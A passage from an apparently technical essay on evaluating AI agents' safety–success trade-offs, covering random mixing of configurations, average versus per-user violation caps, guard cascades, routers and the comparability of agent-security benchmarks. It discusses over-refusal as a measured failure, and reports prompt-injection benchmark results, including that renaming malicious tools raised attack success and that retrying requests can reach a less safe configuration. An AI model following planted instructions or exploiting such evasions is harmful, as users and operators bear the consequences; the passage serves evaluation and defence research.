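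A random mix can also fall short of its plotted point when people can retry a request. Suppose A always blocks a particular forbidden request and C always carries it out. On the chart, an equal mix of the two blocks the request half the time, which is correct for a single attempt. But someone who submits it five times, with a new draw each time, has a 97% chance of reaching C at least once.

Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed rules partly for this reason and partly because they make debugging easier. If a harmful request gets through a fixed rule, engineers can resubmit it and see the same decision. To reproduce a decision made by a coin flip, they would also need a record of the draw. But a fixed rule removes only one source of luck. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their defences already struggle against attackers who adapt, and in their own tests, simply repeating attempts worked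 better than adjusting to earlier failures.

An operator could make resubmission useless by tying the draw to the user or the request, so that the same request always goes to the same configuration. But a person who discovers that they have C can keep using it. Someone who can tell which configuration is running at a given time can also save risky requests for C, so the draw is no longer independent of the task.

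Suppose honest users also retry, so that everyone whose task fails tries once more, and the second attempt is independent of the first. Under the fair mix, completion rises from 56% to 80.6%, and expected violations rise from 6 to 8.6 per 100 requests because those requests now lead to 144 runs. The mix does slightly better than the straight line between A and C, which, recalculated with retries, gives 80.0% completion at that violation level. But an operator who promised no more than six violations per 100 requests would break that promise.

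### What does the cap apply to?

Whether the fair mix satisfies a 6% cap depends on whose rate the cap limits. The next table assumes every user brings the original range of tasks, half of which include outside content.

| The cap applies to | New draw for every task | One draw per user |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all tasks | met (6%) | met (6%) |
| Each user's rate | met (6%) | broken for half of users (10%) |
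| Each type of task | broken for outside content (11%) | broken for outside content (11%) |
| Each configuration in use | broken by C (10%) | broken by C (10%) |

A satisfies all four versions of the cap, but at 40% success. Much of the disagreement over mixing is about which row matters.

If every task gets a new draw, the risk before the draw averages 6% across all tasks, the same as under B. A defender of mixing can add that B's rate is also an average, and that B may be far more dangerous on some tasks than on others. A critic can reply that the operator knows which tasks went to C and had a safer configuration available for each. That reply is hard to answer when a particular person has suffered serious harm, but it matters much less when the harm is minor, such as a misfiled receipt.

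*AgentBoundary*, which tests agents on legitimate tasks that look risky and harmful ones that look routine, uses the average version. Yang and colleagues define the goal as the highest expected success on authorised tasks, subject to a limit on the expected unsafe-action rate over all tasks. They separately record over-refusal, which occurs when an agent fails a legitimate task because it refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step although a safe way forward existed. They insist that over-refusal is a diagnostic measure and not a second reward to trade against success. This is sensible, because a wrongly refused task already lowers the success rate, and a separate reward for refusing less would count the same gain twice.

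*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, also sets its limits on average rates over harmful and benign prompts. On benign prompts, however, 65% of the basic reward depends on giving a useful answer and 35% on not declining. An answer that neither refuses nor helps can therefore still earn the 35%, which is the kind of separate credit that Yang and colleagues reject.

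A cap on average unsafe behaviour can permit the use of a configuration that far exceeds it, as Yang and colleagues' results show. Suppose an operator allows unsafe behaviour on an average of 5% of the disguised harmful tasks. The best single configuration under that cap is Kimi K3, which is unsafe on 0.5% of them and completes 58.7% of the risky-looking legitimate tasks. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B is unsafe on 33.6% and completes 90.2%. Sending a random 13.6% of tasks to the uncensored model and the rest to Kimi K3 would meet the cap exactly and raise completion by 4.3 points, to 63.0%. Applying the 5% cap to each configuration would rule out this mix, because the uncensored model exceeds it.

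*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) gives an example in which only a mix reaches the best result when a requirement applies on average. Three actions have expected rewards of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) on two measures, and the goal is to maximise the second measure while keeping the first at 0.25 or more. The best single action that meets this requirement scores 0.25 on the second measure, while choosing between the other two with equal probability scores 0.5 on average. If every action had to meet the requirement by itself, the action with rewards (0, 1) would be forbidden and the best score would be 0.25. Which formulation is right depends on what the measures stand for.

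The clearest criticisms of average limits come from research on training language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes "safety compensation", in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Mixing A and C has a similar effect under a 6% cap. A is four points below the cap and C is four points above it, so an equal mix meets the cap on average.

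Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study models that become less safe when developers train them for a new task. They prove that a limit on the average loss of safety can hold even when the model becomes much less safe on a sizeable minority of prompts. If the limit is an average loss of 1, for instance, 10% of prompts can each lose 10 as long as the others lose nothing. They propose limiting the share of prompts whose loss exceeds a threshold. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) offers some experimental support for this concern. With Llama 2 7B, limits on the average made the model more likely to refuse unsafe prompts than a fixed penalty did, but that likelihood varied more from prompt to prompt.

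However, an operator could still mix models under Entesari and Fazlyab's proposal. The share of prompts above a threshold is an average in which each prompt counts as 0 or 1, so a random mix can satisfy the limit while including a model that breaks it. The unsafe-action rate on a safety–success chart is already a share of this kind. A limit on shares controls how many cases go badly wrong, but to control who bears the risk, the operator has to apply the limit to each user, type of task or configuration.

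Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%, so they impose a hard constraint against any worsening of their safety measures. They base this partly on aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target is also an average. It protects passengers because it is extremely low, and it would do so much less if a manufacturer could offset a dangerous aircraft design with several safe ones.

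The strictest version is a cap on the outcome of each run. Neither A nor C can meet it, because both sometimes commit violations. An operator who needs certainty about one kind of harm, such as deleting a production database, has to make that action impossible in every configuration, and the weight of the coin then has no effect on that harm.

### Where an average cap is enough

An average cap is reasonable when harms are small, reversible and independent. Suppose an agent files expense receipts, a violation means changing a category without permission, and an accountant can undo each change in a minute. Over 1,000 tasks, B and the fair mix both cause about 60 violations, but B completes 500 tasks and the mix completes 560. Requiring every configuration to stay below 6% would lose the 60 extra tasks without saving the accountant any work.

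If harms are small and reversible, the sixtieth does about as much damage as the first, so only the total matters. If they are also independent, the total is predictable and will fall between about 45 and 75 in 95% of batches. Retries cause little trouble as long as users have nothing to gain from a violation and the operator counts every run. Random assignment also provides a fair comparison of A and C on real tasks.

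Gupta and colleagues note that institutions already use lotteries and tie-breaking, but say that anyone who randomises decisions should explain and justify the randomness and make it auditable. They also suggest limiting it to cases where the system is uncertain. For an agent, that would mean sending clear cases to a fixed configuration and choosing a configuration at random only for the others. The choice would then depend on the task, so the operator would have to measure the result instead of reading it off the line.

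Independence is the easiest condition to get wrong. Suppose C's violations all come from one flaw, which affects every task on one day in ten and none on other days. C still averages 10%, and the fair mix still averages 60 violations per 1,000 daily tasks. But the mix produces about 10 violations on nine days out of ten and about 510 on the tenth, when the accountant's corrections take eight and a half hours instead of ten minutes. An operator can check whether C's past violations cluster by date or source.

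## What does a dent in the frontier mean, and is the hull the limit?

B is on the frontier, but choosing between A and C by a fair coin toss completes 56% of tasks, compared with B's 50%, at the same 6% unsafe-action rate. The frontier therefore has a dent at B. Whether B is worth keeping depends on whether the operator is allowed to choose between A and C at random.

### Why no weighting selects B

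B is an unsupported point, meaning that it is not the best choice under any weighted sum of the two measures. If each percentage point of violations cancels out w points of success, B beats A only when w is below 2.5 and beats C only when w is above 5.5. Those limits are the slopes of the lines from A to B and from B to C, so each extra point of violations gains 2.5 points of success on the first move and 5.5 on the second. Any weighting that favors moving from A to B therefore also favors moving on to C.

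If the slope on a chart gets steeper from left to right at a point, that point is always unsupported. After deleting it, the evaluator needs to check the remaining points in the same way, because a wide dent can contain several unsupported points.

For every w, A or C beats B by at least six points. The fair mix of A and C scores 56 − 6w and B scores 50 − 6w, so B is always six points behind the mix. The mix's score is the average of A's and C's, so one of them must score at least as high as the mix. B comes closest to the better of the two at w = 4, where A and C both score 32 and B scores 26.

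A developer who tunes an agent by maximising a weighted sum will therefore never choose B. *Which Model for Which Role?*, the study of workflows that assign a model to each role, describes a search method that partly shares this limitation. In a simplified case, one half of the search ranks combinations by quality minus a multiple of cost, so it can't rank an unsupported point first. The method still found some unsupported points because it reports every combination it has tried that looks undominated. On HotpotQA, it recovered an average of 74% of the 15 frontier points, or about 11, although only six are supported. This took 30% of the cost of testing every combination.

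Other kinds of score can select B. Suppose an operator wants at least 50% success and at most 6% violations, and scores each configuration by the larger of its two misses, counting each point of excess violations as five points of missing success. A misses by 10 points and C by 20, while B meets both targets.

### Keeping B or dropping it

If mixing is acceptable, the operator should discard B, because at any cap of 6% or higher, some mix or single configuration on the hull does better.

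If the operator may deploy only fixed configurations, for example because users can retry requests until the random draw favours them, B is the right choice under a 6% cap. The step frontier is then the accurate one to draw, because the hull shows 56% success at that cap and no permitted configuration achieves it. B remains the best choice until the cap reaches 10%, when C becomes available. Without B, the operator would have to use A and lose ten percentage points of success.

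By the same comparison, ruling out random mixing lowers the achievable success by six points at a 6% cap and by nearly 22 points at a cap just below 10%, where the hull has almost reached C but the staircase is still at B.

### A test for mixtures

Spotting dents by eye becomes unreliable with dozens of configurations. Elahi and colleagues prove that, in general, a configuration is on the frontier of what mixing can achieve exactly when no weighted average of the others is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a computer can search for them by linear programming.

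With two measures, an evaluator only needs to check mixes of two configurations. For B, one must be safer than B and the other less safe, which gives six pairs, counting those with the do-nothing agent. Only the mix of A and C beats B's 50% success at 6% violations. At that violation rate, A and E reach 48.9%, A and D reach 48%, and no pair that includes the do-nothing agent exceeds 43.2%. An evaluator who compared B only with a mix of A, the safest working agent, and E, the most capable, would wrongly conclude that no mix beats B.

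In the three-action example from Elahi and colleagues described earlier, the action with rewards of (0.25, 0.25) fails this test. That action leaves a system alone, while the other two intervene in it. Neither intervention alone dominates leaving the system alone, but a fair coin toss between them does, with average rewards of (0.25, 0.5).

Their learning algorithm drops an action only when the data are strong enough to certify that a mix beats it, which is a stricter test than comparing raw averages. An evaluator with small samples should apply the same standard before dropping B.

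### How common are dents?

*Which Model for Which Role?* tested all 100 combinations of ten models in two roles on 200 HotpotQA questions and found that most of the frontier points were unsupported. But on each of its eight benchmarks, including HotpotQA, the supported points alone dominated more than 99.9% of the area that the whole frontier dominates.

Every frontier point adds one to the count, but it adds to the area only the region that no other point covers. For B, that region is a rectangle from 6% to 10% violations and from 40% to 50% success, or 40 square points. The whole staircase, out to 100% violations, covers 7,480 square points, of which 6,400 lie under the long flat step to the right of E. Dropping B therefore keeps 99.5% of the area, even though some operators lose ten points of success. If the chart stopped at 20% violations, dropping B would keep only 96.3%.

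The HotpotQA chart probably has a similar shape. Its cost axis extends just past the most expensive combination, and the models' output prices range from $0.15 to $25 per million tokens. The cheap combinations must therefore fall in a narrow strip at the left, where even a deep dent covers little area.

The two benchmarks with no unsupported points also had the fewest combinations, 23 and 36. All of these figures concern cost and quality, so dents may be more or less common when violations replace cost.

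### Where dents come from

Some dents appear only because few designs exist. We shouldn't expect five agents built from different models and harnesses to fall along a smooth outward curve, and a dent may just mean that nobody has yet built a good agent for that part of the chart.

A dent in the curve of a single guardrail is more informative. Suppose a guard scores each task's risk before the agent starts work, and A, B and C are the same agent with the guard's threshold set to strict, medium and loose. Moving from A to B admits a band of tasks that adds 4 points of violations and 10 points of success. Moving from B to C admits a second band, which the guard scored as riskier, that adds 4 points of violations and 22 points of success. The guard ranked the two bands in the wrong order, because the second adds more than twice as much success for the same increase in violations.

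The operator can swap them by running everything A admits plus the further band, and declining the tasks in between. That gives 2 + 4 = 6% violations and 40 + 22 = 62% success, six points more success than the coin. On the chart, the swap reflects B through the midpoint of the line from A to C, moving it from six points below the line to six points above. This works only if the three settings are nested, meaning each looser setting admits everything the stricter one did. There is no equivalent swap when B is a different model from A and C.

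Flach and Wu proposed this repair for ROC curves in 2005. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, liken it to reversing the answers of a classifier that does worse than chance. They also show that it can miss improvements, because it works on one dent at a time. In their example, two yes-or-no signals sort cases into four groups:

| Group | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Ratio |
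|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
| Q | 60% | 9.9% | 6.1 |
| R | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| S | 0% | 40% | 0 |

The original classifier labels Q positive at its strictest setting, then adds S and then P. Its operating points, as (false positives, true positives) in per cent, are (9.9, 60), (49.9, 60) and (50, 90). Flach and Wu's repair swaps S and P, which moves the middle point to (10, 90) and leaves the other two unchanged. Barreno and colleagues instead sort all the groups by their ratios and add them in that order, which gives (0.1, 30), (10, 90) and (60, 100). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule using the same two signals can find more positives at the same false-positive rate.

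Sampling noise also produces dents, and ruling it out takes a lot of data. If an evaluator runs A, B and C on 100 harmful and 100 benign tasks each, with independent results, the measured depth of the dent at B has a standard error of about 13 points. Most of that error comes from the violation rates, because each point of error in B's violation rate shifts the comparison by four points of success. For a six-point dent to be twice its standard error, each configuration would need about 1,900 tasks of each kind. Running all three on the same tasks would probably reduce that number, but few agent benchmarks have close to that many tasks.

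If the dent is only noise, swapping the bands gains nothing. *ROC convex hull and nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation* (Lim and Won, 2012) gives a reason to draw the hull instead, by proving that if the true curve has no dents, the hull is its maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the dent-free curve that makes the observed data most probable. The estimate pools neighbouring bands that appear to be in the wrong order and treats them as equally risky. For the guard above, it would replace the dent at B with the straight line from A to C.

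This justification for the hull doesn't involve a coin, but it applies only where a dent-free curve is plausible, as it is for one guard with a sensible risk score but not for a chart of unrelated agents. To decide between pooling the bands and swapping them, the operator can run both bands on fresh tasks and see whether the one the guard rated riskier still brings more success per violation.

Lim and Won also suggest measuring the hull's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the positive and negative cases with replacement and computing a new hull each time. Resampling the two groups separately shows which contributes more of the uncertainty, and so which kind of task to add.

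### Luck pushes the hull outwards

Suppose five configurations each have a true success rate of 50% and an evaluator runs each on 100 tasks. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring configuration appears to succeed about 55.8% of the time, which is 5.8 points too high. With 20 equal configurations the error grows to about 9.3 points. Running four times as many tasks halves the error. It also shrinks if the configurations tend to succeed on the same tasks, because their measured rates then tend to be too high or too low together.

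This kind of selection happens along the whole length of a hull. An unlucky configuration falls inside and no longer affects the line, while a lucky one becomes a corner and raises the edges on both sides, so good luck affects more of a hull than of a staircase. If C happened to score 78% instead of 72%, the hull would rise by six points at a 10% cap and by three points at a 6% cap. The staircase would also rise by six points at 10%, but at 6% it would stay at B's 50%.

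The remedy is to choose the hull's corners on one set of tasks and measure them on another, as Davis and Goadrich recommend for thresholds. Whichever of the five equal configurations does best on the first 100 tasks will average 50% on the next 100.

Kramár and colleagues followed this procedure to train their probes, small classifiers that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, picked the version with the lowest error on validation data and reported its error on separate test data. For one design, the typical version had a weighted test error of 0.031 and the selected version 0.025. The version that happened to do best on the test data had an error of 0.019, so choosing on that data would have made the probe look considerably better. Luck may not explain the whole gap between 0.025 and 0.019, because the validation prompts differed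 in kind from the test prompts, and more similar prompts might have led to a better choice.

A frontier's overall shape can carry over to new tasks even when the configurations on it change. *Which Model for Which Role?* tested its recommended combinations on held-out queries from two benchmarks. They kept at least 99.93% of the area under the new frontier but included only two-thirds of its points on average. Some of the points were missing because the search was incomplete, having spent only 30% of the cost of testing everything.

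### Two guards can beat a coin

Even a perfectly measured hull limits only what random mixing can achieve with the configurations on the chart. Random mixing chooses a configuration without using any information about the task, so a rule that uses some of that information can do better.

Suppose two guards each catch 80% of unsafe actions and raise false alarms on 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent among unsafe actions and among harmless ones. If either guard can block an action, an unsafe action gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A harmless action gets through only when both allow it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

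| Rule | Unsafe actions caught | False alarms | Single-guard hull at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if both guards object | 64% | 1% | 8% |
| Use one guard | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Block if either guard objects | 96% | 19% | 82% |

To reach the hull's 82%, an operator would use one guard on 90% of actions and block the other 10% without checking them. This blind blocking catches few extra unsafe actions because it is no more likely to block them than harmless ones. By contrast, a guard is eight times as likely to object to an unsafe action as to a harmless one, and two guards are 64 times as likely to both object.

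Barreno and colleagues prove that, for any number of independent classifiers that do better than chance, the rules "all must agree" and "any one is enough" both give points strictly above the hull.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it, adding a second guard can make results worse. In another of their examples, one classifier catches 70% of positives with 20% false alarms, and the other catches 42.5% with 40%. Both are better than chance. But flagging a case when either classifier does catches 80% with 50% false alarms, while the hull of the two reaches 81.25% at the same false-alarm rate. Flagging it only when both do catches 32.5% with 10% false alarms, against the hull's 35%. The best rules treat the weaker classifier's alarm as a sign that the case is negative, because in this example its mistakes are related to the other's.

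The hull is the best possible curve when the classifiers are nested and their groups are in the right order. One guard at several thresholds is nested, so combining its settings adds nothing if its risk scores are well ordered. Two guards built on the same language model with similar prompts may nearly meet both conditions, in which case running both would cost more and catch little extra.

An operator therefore has to measure how guards behave together. Barreno and colleagues count how often each combination of verdicts occurs among positive cases and among negative cases, then sort the combinations by the ratio of the two frequencies, as in the four-group example. The number of combinations doubles with each added guard, so five guards have 32, and some may never appear in a small benchmark.

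### Cascades and routers

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for Gemini that uses a probe as its first guard and calls a language model, which takes more compute, only when the probe is unsure. Used alone, the probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 2.04%. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would lower the probe's error only to about 2.59%. Sending the 8% on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either guard alone.

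Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on the prompts where the probe's confidence was high. The error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers tuned the thresholds on their test data, so some of the advantage could be due to selection. Still, choosing randomly between the probe and Flash could not be expected to do better than using Flash alone.

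Routers apply the same idea to whole models by predicting which one will handle a request best. *ROUTERBENCH* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) made the random mix the baseline a router has to beat. Its "Zero router" picks models at random along the convex hull of cost and quality, without reading the request.

The coin was hard to beat. They collected answers from 11 models on eight datasets and trained simple routers on 70% of the questions. One router picked a model based on how each had done on similar questions. On the remaining questions, the routers did better than the coin on two datasets, about as well on two and worse on two, so none had a significant overall advantage.

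Hu and colleagues also simulated cascades that start with the cheapest model and move to a more expensive one whenever a judge rejects the answer. These clearly beat the random mix on three datasets when the judge's error rate was at most 10%, but their performance fell quickly once it exceeded 20%. For an AI agent, the judge would have to step in before the agent acted, because a later rejection can't undo an action such as sending an email.

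*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, uses different baselines: a uniform random choice among all the models, the best single model, and an oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one. The uniform choice is far too easy to beat because it uses bad models as often as good ones. On a set of 20 small models, the router RouterDC was 46.6% more accurate than the uniform choice but 8.8% less accurate than the best single model.

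The best single model is a much better standard. It is the highest point of the hull, so for the most accurate routers, comparing against it is equivalent to comparing against the hull. In a comparison of 13 large models, the best router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, and another setting of the same router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. No random mix of the 13 models could do either. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models. A router that is cheaper and less accurate than GPT-5 could be above or below the hull, and only a comparison with a random mix of the same cost would show which.

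Routers may have a lot of room to improve. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that, after correcting for lucky answers, an ideal router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost. The correction is necessary because an oracle that picks whichever model happened to be right benefits from luck, as the corners of a hull do.

Real routers are still far from this ideal, especially on unfamiliar requests. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on queries unlike the router's training data when cost was ignored. The paper adds that some cases where the best model fails and another succeeds may be due to chance variation in the models' answers.

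These comparisons concern quality and cost, but a router can also improve safety. In the earlier example, using A for tasks with outside content and C for everything else gave 3% violations and 55% success, 11 points above the hull. Even if the router misses a tenth of the tasks with outside content and sends them to C, the result is 3.7% violations and 56.7% success, still about 10 points above the hull.

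This router is a new configuration with its own operating point, so the operator can mix it with others. Mixing the perfect version of the router with C gives about 62% success at a 6% cap, up from 56% with A and C. The router also dominates B, so even an operator who can't use a coin toss no longer needs B. The router's violation rate is 4% on outside content and 2% on other tasks, so it satisfies a 6% cap on each type of task, which the coin toss between A and C does not.

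## Can frontiers from different benchmarks be compared or averaged?

Every frontier so far has come from a single benchmark, but developers usually test an agent on several. They can average each configuration's results across benchmarks, as long as they use the same benchmarks and weights for every configuration, but they can't draw a single frontier through points from different benchmarks. Averaging the frontiers themselves is also risky, because the result is often better than any configuration can achieve.

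### Points from two benchmarks on one chart

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built AgentDyn, a new benchmark of attacks on agents, and compared it with the older AgentDojo. One model they tested, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. Under attack, it completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo, where 1.9% of attacks succeeded, and 53.4% on AgentDyn, where 9.0% succeeded. On a shared chart, the AgentDojo point would dominate the AgentDyn point, although both belong to the same model.

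A line between points from different benchmarks does not show what random mixing would achieve. Suppose X has 4% violations and 60% success on benchmark 1, and Y has 10% and 80% on benchmark 2. Choosing between X and Y by a coin toss on benchmark 1 mixes their results on that benchmark, where Y's rates may be very different from 10% and 80%. To reach the midpoint of the line, an operator would need a workload split evenly between the two benchmarks, with X handling all of benchmark 1's tasks and Y all of benchmark 2's. To reach the point a quarter of the way from X to Y, three-quarters of the tasks would have to come from benchmark 1. Each point on the line requires a different workload, so no policy on a fixed set of tasks can trace it. This is why the mixing theorem requires a common distribution of tasks.

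Benchmarks can also define a violation or a success differently. SABench treats stopping to ask as the right response to an ambiguous request. On AgentDyn, agents that stopped to ask for confirmation left their tasks unfinished, so Li and colleagues told them to continue without asking. The attacks differ too, since an attacker in AgentDojo can write in the main text of someone else's website, whereas one in AgentDyn can only buy an advertising banner.

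*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks. Twelve used the attack success rate or a close variant as their main measure, 24 reported nothing about usefulness, and only two weighted violations by severity. The survey also compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no agreement between the rankings. That result is doubtful because the AgentDojo scores, which appear to show three of the strongest models falling for every attack, may be reversed.

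Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provide better evidence that rankings differ between benchmarks. They ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, InjecAgent tests whether they follow instructions planted in tool results, and R-Judge tests how well a model judges records of other agents' behavior. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but the second least robust on InjecAgent. On R-Judge it recognized only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may make a weak model look safer than it is.

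Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off across seven models between AgentHarm safety and recognising harmless records on R-Judge (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a trade-off between two benchmarks' scores on a handful of models is weak evidence of a general one. Benchmarks that test similar behavior can agree much better. For example, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) after an adjustment for general knowledge.

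A chart can still plot violations on one benchmark against success on another if every configuration ran on both. Each point then shows one configuration's average violations and average success, and random mixing works as it does when evaluators measure safety and usefulness on separate tasks.

### One setting, four operating points

Even a guardrail with fixed thresholds can have very different error rates on different benchmarks. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift and set its thresholds using held-out safe runs from the same benchmark. They recorded the highest risk score in each run and chose a threshold that only a small share of these scores exceeded. For example, with 99 runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold would be the 95th lowest score. A new safe run from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, but this guarantee doesn't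 extend to runs from elsewhere.

The next table shows their results with the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, along with results for TRACES, a rival guardrail. Each entry gives the share of unsafe runs caught, the share of safe runs flagged and the F1 score, all in per cent.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 / 3.7 / 96.4 | 96.3 / 33.3 / 87.1 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 / 29.4 / 74.9 | 35.0 / 20.0 / 46.6 |
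| Agent Security Bench | 74.2 / 13.6 / 82.1 | 16.2 / 21.8 / 27.3 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 / 9.8 / 82.9 | 72.8 / 36.1 / 70.7 |

DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was 29.4% on AgentDojo, about eight times its rate on SafetyDrift. The SafetyDrift figure probably represents one false alarm in 27 safe runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, still well below the AgentDojo rate. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the thresholds with data from the environment where the guardrail will be used.

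F1 is a common summary of a guardrail's accuracy. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe runs caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on the share of the benchmark's runs that are unsafe, so F1 can change when the guardrail's error rates don't. Suppose a guardrail catches 80% of unsafe runs and flags 10% of safe ones. Its F1 is 84% if half of the runs are unsafe and 59% if a tenth are. Fawcett points out that the two rates on a ROC graph don't depend on that share, because each is calculated from only safe or only unsafe runs.

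A guardrail that flags everything has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe cases. On R-Judge, where π is 52.7%, it is 69.0%. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored below that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

TRACES's F1 fell from 87.1% on SafetyDrift to 27.3% on Agent Security Bench, where it caught only 16.2% of unsafe runs. With recall that low, F1 can't exceed 27.9% even if every alarm is correct, so the balance of safe and unsafe runs doesn't explain the drop. TRACES also flagged a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe ones on Agent Security Bench.

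### From AgentDojo to AgentDyn

AgentDyn contains 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, which are combined with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. Its tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. All 60 require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. AgentDyn's tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds.

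The table shows some of the AgentDyn results. All the defences protect GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Tool filtering | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

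At least part of the order changed between AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, undefended GPT-4o completed about half of its tasks under attack, and most of the defences Li and colleagues compared stayed above half. On AgentDyn, all four GPT-4o defences in that comparison fell far below the undefended agent.

The most extreme case is CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. It stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and still completes many tasks, but on AgentDyn it completes none, which puts it at the same point as the do-nothing agent.

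With GPT-4o, repeating the prompt led to slightly more completed tasks and fewer successful attacks than no defence, as it did on AgentDojo's banking tasks in the study described earlier. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered completion under attack from 57.0% to 49.1% and raised successful attacks from 20.6% to 23.9%. The rise in successful attacks could be chance, but the drop in completion probably isn't. A dominance result for one model therefore may not hold for another, even on the same benchmark.

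AgentDyn probably makes plan-based defences look worse than they would be in ordinary use, since Li and colleagues designed every task to require replanning, while AgentDojo probably makes them look better. A company could estimate how many of its own tasks require replanning and weight the two benchmarks' results accordingly. It would also need results for current models, since Li and colleagues focused on older ones because newer models were probably trained on the standard attack wording.

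### The same threat with a different name

Renaming a tool can move a configuration's point. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three benchmarks without changing the task, the attacker's goal, the environment or the scoring rules. Agent Security Bench gives many malicious tools alarming names, so they changed names such as DNSPoisoning to ones such as DNSConfiguration. MCPTox hides malicious instructions in the descriptions of neutrally named tools, so they gave those tools threatening names.

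The table shows attack success rates before and after. On Agent Security Bench, an attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the malicious tool and never refuses.

| Benchmark and change | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, neutral names | 36.7% → 48.3% | 20.9% → 34.1% |
| MCPTox, threatening names | 32.0% → 21.0% | 9.0% → 4.9% |

These shifts are as large as many reported differences between models. Under the original names on Agent Security Bench, GPT-5-mini's attack success rate is about 16 points higher than Haiku's. The gap is less than three points when GPT-5-mini under the original names is compared with Haiku under the neutral ones.

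It isn't clear that threatening words caused the changes. On MCPTox, a neutral name of similar length and form lowered GPT-5-mini's attack success rate by 8.5 points, compared with 11 points for the threatening name. Two sets of runs with identical inputs differed by about two points, so chance explains only a little of the neutral name's effect. On Agent Security Bench, a new name can also suggest a different function. When Karamchandani and colleagues looked for closely matched neutral names for 32 tools, only 10 passed a blind check that the name still described the tool's function.

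Attackers often choose the names of their own tools, so one could argue that a harmless-sounding name is a better attack. In that case, the original benchmark understates the danger, but with or without this argument, its score applies to only one wording of the threat.

On AgentDojo, giving ordinary tools threatening names changed GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate by only half a point. Completion fell by 5.4 points on tasks that needed the renamed tool but rose by 5.2 points on tasks that didn't, so something other than the name may have affected both results. Karamchandani and colleagues leave open whether renaming can reverse a ranking, though it didn't reverse the order of their two models on either of the other benchmarks.

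### Averaging at a fixed setting or a fixed rate

Fawcett describes two ways to average the ROC curves that one classifier produces on several test sets. Threshold averaging fixes the threshold and averages both the false-positive and true-positive rates. Vertical averaging fixes the false-positive rate and averages the true-positive rates.

Threshold averaging measures the average performance of a configuration that an operator can deploy unchanged. With its fixed thresholds, DreamGuard caught an average of 81.2% of unsafe runs and flagged an average of 14.1% of safe ones across the four benchmarks. An operator whose runs came equally from the four sources should expect those rates.

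A vertical average at 5% false alarms would need a different threshold on each benchmark, with a much stricter one on AgentDojo. To use those thresholds, the operator would have to know which benchmark each task resembled. Fawcett reports Holte's related objection that researchers often can't control the false-positive rate directly but can control the threshold.

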